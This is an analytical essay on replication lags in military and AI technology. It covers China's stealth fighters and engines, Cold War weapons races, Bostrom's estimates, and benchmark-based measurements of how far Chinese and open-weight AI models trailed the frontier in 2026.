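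However, a rival may not need to match the leader's best weapon. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", partly because reliable drones were harder to develop than most people thought. Azerbaijan used Turkish drones to great effect the following year, and both sides in Ukraine have since used enormous numbers of drones, most of them far simpler than the best American ones. The argument about complexity may hold for the most advanced weapons but still be a poor guide to how soon rivals will have something useful.

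### Chinese fighters in 2026

Gilli and Gilli predicted that China could not catch up cheaply or quickly by copying, but they didn't predict that it would fail. They gave no date, so their forecast can't be tested as a whole, though several of their more specific judgements can be.

Gilli and Gilli came closest to being right about engines. Chinese engines in a copy of the Russian Su-27 fighter at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20 fighters flew with Russian engines, which Gilli and Gilli took as a sign that the Chinese ones were unreliable. But China solved that problem fairly soon after their article appeared. By the 2021 show, the J-20 was flying with Chinese engines from the WS-10 series, and a version of the WS-10 became the standard engine for new J-20s.

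The WS-15, the more powerful engine intended for the J-20, has taken much longer. It first ran in 2006, and a prototype J-20 reportedly flew with two of them in 2023. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the upgraded J-20As rehearsing for the Zhuhai show on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10s, and that nobody outside China knows how many aircraft have the newer engine. WS-15 prototypes reportedly produced at least 36,000 pounds of thrust, with a goal of 40,000. The best WS-10s produce 32,000 to 35,000.

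The new engine is supposed to let the J-20 supercruise, or fly faster than sound for long periods without the afterburner, which gives extra thrust but burns a lot of fuel. Newdick thinks the delay could mean the WS-15 has problems or the latest WS-10s are good enough. A commentator quoted by Li (2026), in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A*, says the engines introduced in 2021 already allow sustained supersonic cruise. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, so the claim needs some caution.

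China has been better at producing stealth fighters than the 2019 article might have led readers to expect. Republika's *China Diperkirakan Punya Lebih 500 Jet Siluman J-20, Lampaui Armada F-35A AS* (2026) reports an estimate that China has more than 500 J-20s, which would exceed the US Air Force's F-35A fleet. The United States built fewer than 200 F-22s. China's air force would be unlikely to buy so many J-20s if they barely worked.

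China's newer designs also suggest that its software has improved. Trevithick (2026), in *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights*, describes continued changes to the J-36, a large stealth jet now in flight tests. The jet has no tail or canards, so it relies heavily on software to stay under control. In 2018, Gilli and Gilli doubted that a Chinese stealth drone displayed as a mock-up was close to ready for service. Eight years later, China was publicising a different stealth drone, the GJ-11, including its first live-fire strike and its flights alongside crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters, according to Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*.

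The J-20's performance relative to the F-22 is still uncertain. Gilli and Gilli warned in 2018 that photographs reveal very little about a modern aircraft, because its sensors and software matter most. The two fighters have never met in combat. China was 12 years behind in fielding a comparable fighter if the J-20 of 2017 counts, but probably more than 21 years behind if only a J-20 with the WS-15 engine does. Gilli and Gilli seem to have been right that stolen designs gave China no easy shortcut, but they probably underestimated how much its aircraft industry would improve with practice.

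### Money and organisation as separate barriers

A country that can build an advanced weapon may still be unable to use it well. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes a US Air Force analysis, according to which China credits the success of American stealth to advanced technology, when it came from using stealth as one part of a coordinated air campaign. China may have since learned that lesson, if it ever missed it. Li makes much the same point about the J-20 and describes it operating with early-warning aircraft and tankers.

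Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is a broader account of why some countries adopt military innovations and others don't. As FPRI's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises it, a country needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Even a rich country may be unable to make those changes. A small armed group with very little money may adopt a cheap innovation, such as suicide bombing, because it has few established habits to give up.

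Aircraft carriers require both a lot of money and changes in how a navy works. The ship, its aircraft and its escorts are extremely expensive. The navy also has to train pilots to land on a short, moving deck, often at night, while deck crews fuel and arm other aircraft a few metres away. Senior officers may have to accept that aircraft matter more than the ships they used to command. Dreadnoughts were expensive too, but a navy that already had battleships could use them with much the same crews and routines. That may have helped Germany get good results from its new ships quickly.

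China bought an unfinished Soviet carrier from Ukraine in 1998 and commissioned it in 2012. Its carrier fighter, the J-15, was based on a Russian design more than 30 years old. The J-15's engines were so weak that it could take off from the ship's ramp with only half its fuel or only four missiles. Catapults can launch heavier aircraft, but China had no carrier with catapults until the Fujian entered service in November 2025. China therefore had a carrier and a fighter for years before it could launch a fully loaded fighter from a carrier.

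Rivals face most of the difficulty of learning to use a weapon after they have built it, so that difficulty prolongs the leader's military advantage but not the replication lag. However, in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz raises the possibility that China could develop advanced AI later than the United States but put it to military use faster.

### Predicting from the rival's record

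Whether a rival has enough organisational capability depends on the technology as well as the rival, because some technologies require more of it than others. China's record varies from one kind of weapon to another. Lewis judged in 2014 that China could manufacture modern weapons but, except in a few areas such as missiles, did not yet have the research capability to develop them. A single rating of China's organisations as good or bad would have been wrong about either its missiles or its engines. The technology alone doesn't explain the results either, because countries trying to build a stealth fighter have had very different results.

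The argument can also become circular if a rival is judged badly organised because it failed. Avoiding this requires a measure of organisational capacity that is available before the outcome is known. In an earlier debate about suicide bombing, Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, disputed how Horowitz measured this capacity, including whether an organisation's age or size was the better guide. Neither seems reliable for building weapons, since a large, old aircraft company may be experienced, set in its ways, or both.

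A rival's most recent product of the same kind is probably a better guide to how its next one will turn out than its wealth or its success in other industries. China's earlier engines needed an overhaul every 30 hours, which was good reason to expect trouble with the WS-15. Japan's wealth and success in electronics were poor guides to how the F-2 would turn out.

A rival's record goes out of date, however, because building one aircraft trains people to build the next. China's record in 2019 was a reasonable guide to the next few years but a poor one to the next 20. The J-20's designers came from an industry that had mostly built old Soviet designs, but the J-36 comes from the company that has built some 500 J-20s.

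## How well do these features predict the lags seen in history?

The table below rates eleven technologies on the six features, ordered from the shortest lag to one that has not yet ended. If the features predict the lag, the ratings for material bottlenecks, tacit knowledge and systems integration should be high where lags are long, and those for public science and copyable artifacts should be high where lags are short. The ratings are rough judgements about the technology itself and don't account for what the rival already had.

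| Technology | First demonstration | Rival's match | Lag | Material bottleneck | Tacit knowledge | Systems integration | Public science | Copyable artifact | Commercial market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | Low | Medium | High | High | Low | Low |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Low |
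| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | High | Medium | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Public-key cryptography (practical method) | Britain, November 1973 | United States, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | Low | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
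| Nene jet engine | Britain, 1944 | Soviet Union, by October 1949 | 4 to 5 years | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| B-29 bomber | United States, September 1942 | Soviet Union, May 1947 | 4 years 8 months | Low | Medium | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Multiple-warhead missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years | Low | Medium | High | Low | Low | Low |
| IBM System/360 | United States, 1965 | Soviet Union, 1972 | 7 years | Low | Medium | High | High | High | High |
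| Stealth fighter (F-22) | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | 12 years | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 5 nm chips | Taiwan, 2020 | China, not yet | At least 6 years | High | High | High | Medium | Low | High |

The dates for the multiple-warhead missile, System/360, the fighter and the chips show when each side put the technology into service or production, not when it first worked.

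### Bostrom's six races

The best-known list of such lags is in Bostrom (2014), who wanted to estimate how far ahead of its rivals a leading AI project might be. *Superintelligence* estimates the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union, regardless of which came first, for six technologies: 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for the satellite, 1 for putting a person in space, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for the multiple-warhead missile, which can aim each warhead at a different target.

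Bostrom inferred that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. He compared them with the possible length of a "takeoff", the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Two projects would be very unlikely to go through the transition at the same time if it took days or weeks, but several probably would if it took many years. For lengths in between, either outcome is possible, and even a modest lead might be decisive. Suppose the transition takes a year, and AI does most of the work of improving itself only in the last three months. A project with a six-month lead would then finish three months before its rival entered that final stage.

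Bostrom thought lags had shortened over the centuries. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, over a thousand years after Chinese potters. But he expected some lag to remain even if rivals watched each other closely, because a project that has chosen a worse approach may need many months to switch to a better one.

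The average of the six gaps is about 26 months, but none of them is close to that. Three are four months or less and three are at least three years. The three short ones all come from the same contest in rocketry, so they are closer to one observation than to three. They also depend on what counts as a match. One gap is a month if the American Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight in May 1961 counts as matching Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth that April, but ten months if only an orbital flight counts. Bostrom acknowledges that such choices are somewhat arbitrary. The range "a few months to a few years" holds under most of them, but it looks too short for stealth fighters and leading-edge chips.

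A lag in months also doesn't measure how much power the leader gains. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014) includes an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that a small group with better technology will usually still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, so it tends to sell or share what it has. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

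### Missiles and satellites

Which country led the missile race depends on whether we count tests or deployments. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile 15 months before the United States did. But Bostrom's four months are for deployed missiles, which the United States had first. Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987* also starts its count of deployed missiles in 1959 for the United States and 1960 for the Soviet Union. In 1961, American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had only four of these missiles in place, when the United States had about forty. The Soviet government had decided not to build many of its first model, so its early lead in testing gave it very little advantage.

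The satellite race was short partly because both sides had done most of the work before Sputnik. Each had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite, and each had been developing large rockets since the late 1940s. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on the missile it had tested two months earlier.

### Why the hydrogen bomb was matched so quickly

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and can be far more powerful. The Soviet Union lagged the American test of 1952 by either nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts as its first hydrogen bomb. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) describes the earlier candidate, a test in August 1953 with a force of roughly 400 kilotons. An American panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that fusion had supplied at most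 20% of that force. The Soviet side replied that its bomb was ready for an aircraft to carry, while the American device of 1952 was the size of a building. The first Soviet bomb in the megaton range followed on 22 November 1955. The US Department of Energy's *RDS-37, first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, November 22, 1955* treats this later test as the first, and it is closer to the American test in both design and power.

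Even three years is short for a weapon with the same material bottleneck as the fission bomb and a more difficult design. The Soviet Union had already got past the bottleneck, since it had uranium mines, reactors and a weapons laboratory. It made the hydrogen bomb a high priority after its first atomic test in 1949, but it lacked a workable design.

Stolen information didn't give the Soviet Union a workable hydrogen bomb design. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* summarises a history by the Soviet weapons designer German Goncharov, who used the Russian Presidential Archive. Klaus Fuchs's reports got Soviet physicists interested, but the early American design they described could not work. The Americans found a better one in spring 1951 and tested it about 20 months later. Soviet physicists learned nothing useful from that test and kept working on their version of the early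 design until early 1954, more than a year afterwards. Then they found the better idea themselves and tested it in a little under two years.

The two countries therefore took about equally long to get from the right idea to a test, and nearly all of the three-year lag came from one country having the idea later. This fits Bostrom's point about how long a rival can take to switch approaches, and it suggests that a material bottleneck delays a rival mainly the first time.

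### Do barriers add up?

The marks do fit the lags at the bottom of the table. The stealth fighter and the 5 nm chip are the only technologies marked high for both tacit knowledge and systems integration. The stealth fighter has the longest lag, and the chip's lag has no foreseeable end.

In other cases the marks predict the lag badly. The satellite, the intercontinental missile and the multiple-warhead missile have identical marks on all three barriers, but their lags range from four months to five years. Public-key cryptography had no barrier and needed only ordinary mathematics, yet the Americans took more than three years to match GCHQ. Few people were working on the problem, and those outside GCHQ didn't know that anyone had solved it.

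Copyable artifacts seem to go with longer lags, though they were expected to shorten them. The three technologies marked high on this feature, the Nene, the B-29 and System/360, took rivals between four and seven years to replicate, longer than most of the others. Copying probably didn't cause the delay, because governments tend to copy when they are already well behind. The British estimate that buying the Nene saved the Soviet Union about two years is better evidence of copying's effect, because it compares the same rival with and without the engine.

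A single severe barrier is not enough to cause a long lag, since rockets were extremely hard to integrate and the United States still caught up within months. The delays from several barriers seem to add up when the rival cannot work on them at the same time. The Soviet Union could design its bomb while it was still building reactors, so the slower task determined when it finished. Chipmakers are less able to work in parallel, because they gain much of their skill by running wafers through the machines they plan to use. SMIC was about four years behind TSMC before the ban on EUV machines could have mattered, and the ban seems to have added to that lag.

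### Does the follower matter more than the technology?

Sorting the eleven cases by which country was following puts them almost in order of lag. When Americans were behind, they needed 4 months, 15 months, and 3 years 5 months. The Soviet Union needed between three and seven years in all six of its cases, from jet engines to computers. China has needed 12 years in one case and at least 6 in the other. A guess of five years for every Soviet case, regardless of the technology, would have been wrong by at most about two years. That guess relies on hindsight, but predictions based on the six marks are no more accurate even with hindsight.

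Bostrom's list also gives dates for later followers, so several countries can be compared on the same technology. The figures below show how many years each country was behind the first.

| Technology | The other superpower | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 3 | 16 | 15 |
| Satellite | 0.3 | 8 | 13 |
| Intercontinental missile | 0.3 | 26 | 12 |
| Multiple-warhead missile | 5 | 15 | 37 |

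Differences between the followers account for about 56% of the variance in these 15 lags, and differences between the technologies for about 16%. The rest comes from particular combinations, such as France's late long-range missile. Including other countries in the table would change these shares, but the gap between the first two is large.

Wealth doesn't explain the differences very well. China was much poorer than France, yet it tested a hydrogen bomb a year earlier and deployed an intercontinental missile 14 years earlier. This agrees with Hymans's finding that the states that failed to get the bomb were on average richer than those that succeeded. Total resources matter more than income per head, since neither France nor China could spend what the superpowers did.

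Rivals' will to build the technology explains more of the lags. France's likely targets were much closer than America's, so it had less need for an intercontinental missile. China sent a person into space 42 years after the Soviet Union, but it didn't approve the programme that achieved this until 1992, and the programme then took 11 years. Much of the lag came from a late start, as it did with China's atomic bomb.

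An existing programme is probably the best predictor of the three. In the three cases with the shortest lags, the rival had a large effort under way before the leader's demonstration. China went from its first fission bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in three years, while the United States took seven. But a head start shortens the lag only if the rival's industry is good enough. China was developing a stealth fighter before the F-22 entered service, yet its own fighter entered service 12 years after the F-22.

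Even for the same rival, the lag depends on the technology. The Soviet Union badly wanted both long-range missiles and modern computers. It was ahead in testing the missiles in 1957, but its first copies of IBM's computers came seven years after the originals, in 1972. A sensible forecast would start with how long the rival usually takes, then adjust for the barriers it hasn't yet overcome.

### Adoption lags

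Economists have much larger datasets on how long countries take to adopt technologies, and these seem to point the other way. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Their 2008 draft, which puts the average at 47 years and the median at 35, attributes 54% of the variance to differences between technologies and only 18% to differences between countries. *How do new technologies diffuse*, which extends the work to newer technologies, finds a similar split of 44% and 14%.

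Much of the technology share reflects the year of invention. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, the average adoption lag is 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. In *How do new technologies diffuse*, average lags run from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 2 years for 4G phone networks, and the year of invention alone accounts for 47% of the variation in the logarithm of the lag. The datasets cover two centuries, so this trend can produce far larger differences in lags than it does in a comparison of Cold War weapons. It also does little to predict which of two modern technologies rivals will match first.

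Adoption lags also differ from replication lags in that a pioneer can have a long adoption lag, while only its rivals can have a replication lag. Comin and Hobijn infer the date of adoption from how a country's use of a technology grows. Fast growth that is only starting to slow suggests recent adoption, and a flatter curve suggests early adoption. By this method, the United States, a pioneer of the technology, adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent.

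The adoption data support part of the case that lags depend on the follower. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries quick to adopt one technology tend to be quick with others. They also find, in *World Technology Usage Lags*, that lags in use closely follow lags in income per head. Wealth may predict adoption better than it predicts how soon a country builds a bomb, because widespread use depends on what millions of customers can afford, while a bomb needs only a government willing to pay for it.

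### What eleven cases can't settle

Eleven cases are far too few to separate the effects of six features. Even with random numbers in place of the marks, the best-fitting linear formula would explain, on average, 6/(11 − 1), or 60%, of the variation in the lags. A formula based on the real marks would have to do much better than that before anyone should trust it.

The cases aren't independent, either. Seven of the eleven are races between the United States and the Soviet Union, and several drew on the same rockets or bomb programme. China appears as a follower only in recent cases involving very complex technologies, so its longer lags could be due to the country, the technologies or the period.

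Anyone who scores these technologies today already knows how each race ended, so the scores may be circular, just as it is circular to judge a rival badly organised because it failed. A better test would be to have engineers score each technology from descriptions written before any rival had matched it.

The most serious gap is that most of the cases are successes. Bostrom's list includes the first person in space but not the first person on the Moon, which the Soviet Union tried to match. It gave up in the 1970s after all four launches of its N1 rocket failed. South Africa tested a satellite launcher in 1989 but cancelled the project in 1994, so it appears in his table only as a dash with a note. Iraq's bomb programme is missing from the comparison of eleven cases because it also failed. Leaving out these rivals makes the typical lag look too short, since some might have succeeded with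 a few more years and others might never have.

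## How far behind the frontier are rival AI developers?

Most estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models three to ten months behind the best American ones. Of the eleven technologies from satellites to chips, only satellites were replicated that quickly. Several groups can measure the AI gap repeatedly because developers release new models every few weeks.

### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek R1

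OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Google's DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, according to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' summary of Cottier's research. The weights of a model as good as GPT-3 only became available 23 months after GPT-3's publication, when Meta released OPT-175B, and researchers needed approval to download them.

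Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute, and mostly lacked the insight that such models would be so useful. DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, so anyone going by public dates would have estimated the lag at about a year and a half.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the first Chinese model to pass OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched several of o1-preview's benchmark scores with R1 in January 2025, only 4.3 months later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also puts R1 130 days behind o1-preview, using an index from the benchmarking firm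 Artificial Analysis.

### Measuring a gap

Suppose a benchmark has a threshold at every 5%. A closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, scores 52% in January, and another scores 63% in May. An open-weight model scores 57% in July.

| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | January | July | 6 months |
| 55% | May | July | 2 months |
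| 60% | May | Not yet | Unknown |

The average of the two known gaps is four months. Raschka's method would give two months, because it uses the first closed model that did at least as well as the open-weight one. The method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) would give a range of two to six months, because it uses the nearest closed models above and below the open-weight one. All three figures leave out the 60% threshold, which no open-weight model has crossed yet. If one crosses it the following January, the gap there will be eight months.

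The gap also grows every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Epoch averages the gap over every day in a period, which gives a longer figure than measuring only on release days.

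An index also has to account for some tasks being harder than others. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and models the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It reports capability on a scale where 400 more points means ten times the odds of success on a given task.

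In spring 2026, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 from the American company Anthropic scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

### Estimates for 2026

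Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the gap only in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a person would need. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers several fields, as did its study of V4 Pro, a model from a different Chinese company.

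| Date | Follower | Test | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025, average | Chinese models | Epoch's index | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026, average | Open-weight models | Epoch's index | 4 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | 6 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 | AISI |
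| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Task length | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 3 | Raschka |

Open-weight models also trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and by 5.7 months on a set of hacking tasks that The Decoder describes.

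An analysis of 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026 found that open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind the frontier on private tests, whose questions are not openly available, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

### Why the estimates differ

Developers can train models for a public test, either deliberately or by accidentally including its questions in the training data. V4 Pro scored 90% to Opus 4.6's 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 44% to 60% on CAISI's private programming test. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months, while CAISI's implied eight. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did worst.

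Training towards public tests doesn't explain everything. V4 Pro was also well behind Opus 4.6 on a public set of hacking challenges, scoring 32% against 46%. Both models scored above 90% on CAISI's mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap.

Private tests may also exaggerate the gap. To protect their questions, some testers run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. This probably doesn't explain CAISI's estimate of eight months, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results.

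The estimated gap also depends on which skills an index tests. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, scaling01 calculates a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's main index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months using a preliminary score on Epoch's. More than half of the weight in the first index goes to short programming problems and multi-step tasks done with software tools. Kimi K3 was good at both, but in advanced mathematics it still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

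The gap seems larger on long tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but in a simulated attack on a company network it matched only a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Kimi K3 later completed an average of 17 of that attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

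Epoch AI's four-month figure depends partly on how it treats uncertainty in the scores. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the gap is six months.

The longer figure fits Epoch AI's scores better. The average gap between the best open-weight and closed models was 8 points. The top score rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 161.3 in April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro), or about 1.3 points a month. At that rate, the leaders needed about six months to gain 8 points.

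### Waiting for the follower, and models kept private

A backward-looking gap, which measures how long ago the leader reached a rival's current level, can be much shorter than the time the rival will need to match the leader's best model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of July's Kimi K3. Extrapolating each company's trend, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would both reach Mythos Preview's level in late December, almost nine months after its launch. The trend for Chinese models as a whole pointed to March 2027, a lag of 11 months. Both projected lags are much longer than the four to five months by which Kimi K3 trailed the first frontier model at its level.

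The first of these forecasts may have been slightly pessimistic. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index in early November, and scaling01 estimates that Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview. That suggests a lag of about seven months. But scaling01 used Epoch's index for the forecast, and Kimi K3 did worse on that index than on Artificial Analysis's main one, so K3.1 Pro may not have reached Mythos Preview's level on Epoch's index.

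Companies also use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company released nothing comparable to the general public until Fable 5 on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about five months after Fable 5, and more than eight months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The longer figure overstates the lag, because Moonshot presumably also had its model for a while before releasing it.

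Such delays also occurred with earlier models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, as they assume, it waited only 114 days to release Fable 5. Counting unreleased models would therefore lengthen some of the older gaps too.

### Is the gap narrowing?

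Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They distinguish an early era of simply making models bigger, a reasoning era that began with o1-preview, and an agent era that began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On benchmarks chosen from each era, open-weight models took about 17 months, 8.5 months and 4.8 months, respectively, to match the era's first important closed model.

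The 17-benchmark analysis found the opposite. In its data the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Both results can come from the same few releases:

| Closed model | Open-weight model | What it matched | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Several individual scores | 4.3 months |
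| o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | Overall score | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Overall score | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall score | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues compare a lag of 8.5 months for the updated R1 with 4.8 months for Kimi K2.6, a drop of nearly half. On individual scores, however, the original R1 had already closed several gaps after 4.3 months. Compared with that, a lag of 4.8 or 6 months in 2026 looks like a small increase.

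The halving also depends on which model is taken as the start of the agent era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, though they judged Opus 4.5 more reliable in use. Starting with GPT-5.2 makes the latest catch-up time six months, less than a third shorter than in the reasoning era. Timing only the first model of each era also leaves out the leaders' later progress. OpenAI released o3, a much stronger reasoning model, in April 2025, and by December no Chinese model had passed it on Epoch's index.

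Other measurements give mixed evidence on whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI estimated an average open-weight gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and a gap of four months for early 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Barry's later estimate of 6 to 7 months uses a different index, so it doesn't show that the gap widened again. But AISI's figures don't yet include the time needed to match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

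Extrapolating these trends is risky. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* found that the gap on one popular index would reach zero on 3 December if its trend continued, but that the average gap over 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index.

A similar forecast can be made from Mozilla's figures. The length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 4.4/5.5, or 0.8, of a doubling for closed models. Open-weight models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075, of a doubling on them each month, so at these rates they would catch up in about 11 months. But a follower that learns partly from the leader, for instance through distillation, may slow down as it gets close.

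The gap between Chinese developers and the frontier has clearly shrunk since they needed 14 months to pass GPT-4. Since January 2025, it seems to have widened and narrowed with each release, without a clear trend.

### Lags between American companies

GPT-4 stayed ahead of American rivals for almost as long as it did Chinese ones. It led Epoch's index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since early 2024 and that the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

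Those seven weeks don't quite measure how long rivals take to catch up, because a company's own next model can end its lead. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, led until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later. Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, nearly matched a rival's model. It came out just under seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 161.0, against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. GLM-5.2 followed a week later with 152.7, roughly what the best American models had scored six months earlier.

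A leading company's monopoly therefore tends to end within weeks, when another American company catches up, even if Chinese developers need several more months. But some American developers are further behind. Google DeepMind has at times been about seven months behind the frontier's trend on Epoch's index, and Elon Musk's company xAI more than 11. In December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was six months behind on Raschka's index, about twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

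## What does a rival gain from copying an AI model or its outputs?

A rival that obtains a model's weights has the model's full capability as soon as it can run them, whereas the Soviet Union needed hundreds of factories to copy the B-29.

Running a single copy of a model takes fairly little equipment. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight 141-gigabyte chips. A spy agency could do a good deal of searching for software flaws with a few dozen such servers, but a company offering the model to millions of customers would need many thousands of chips.

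Stolen weights come without the training data or a record of the training methods, and nobody can work these out in full from the weights alone. The thief can adapt the model with some cheap further training but learns little about how to build the next one, much like Kuwait with its desalination plant. It therefore falls behind again when the leader finishes a better model, and must steal again or catch up by its own efforts.

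Even so, a rival should gain more from theft in AI than in most industries. Schneider and Mittelsteadt point out in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* that Chinese firms have struggled to turn blueprints into airliners but learn easily from other people's algorithms.

### Theft and release

When a developer publishes its weights, rivals get the same file they could have stolen, usually with instructions and permission to use it. But the developer chooses which model to publish and when, while a thief might take one that nobody outside the company has used. Theft also gives the thief an advantage over other rivals, because they don't get the model too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models.

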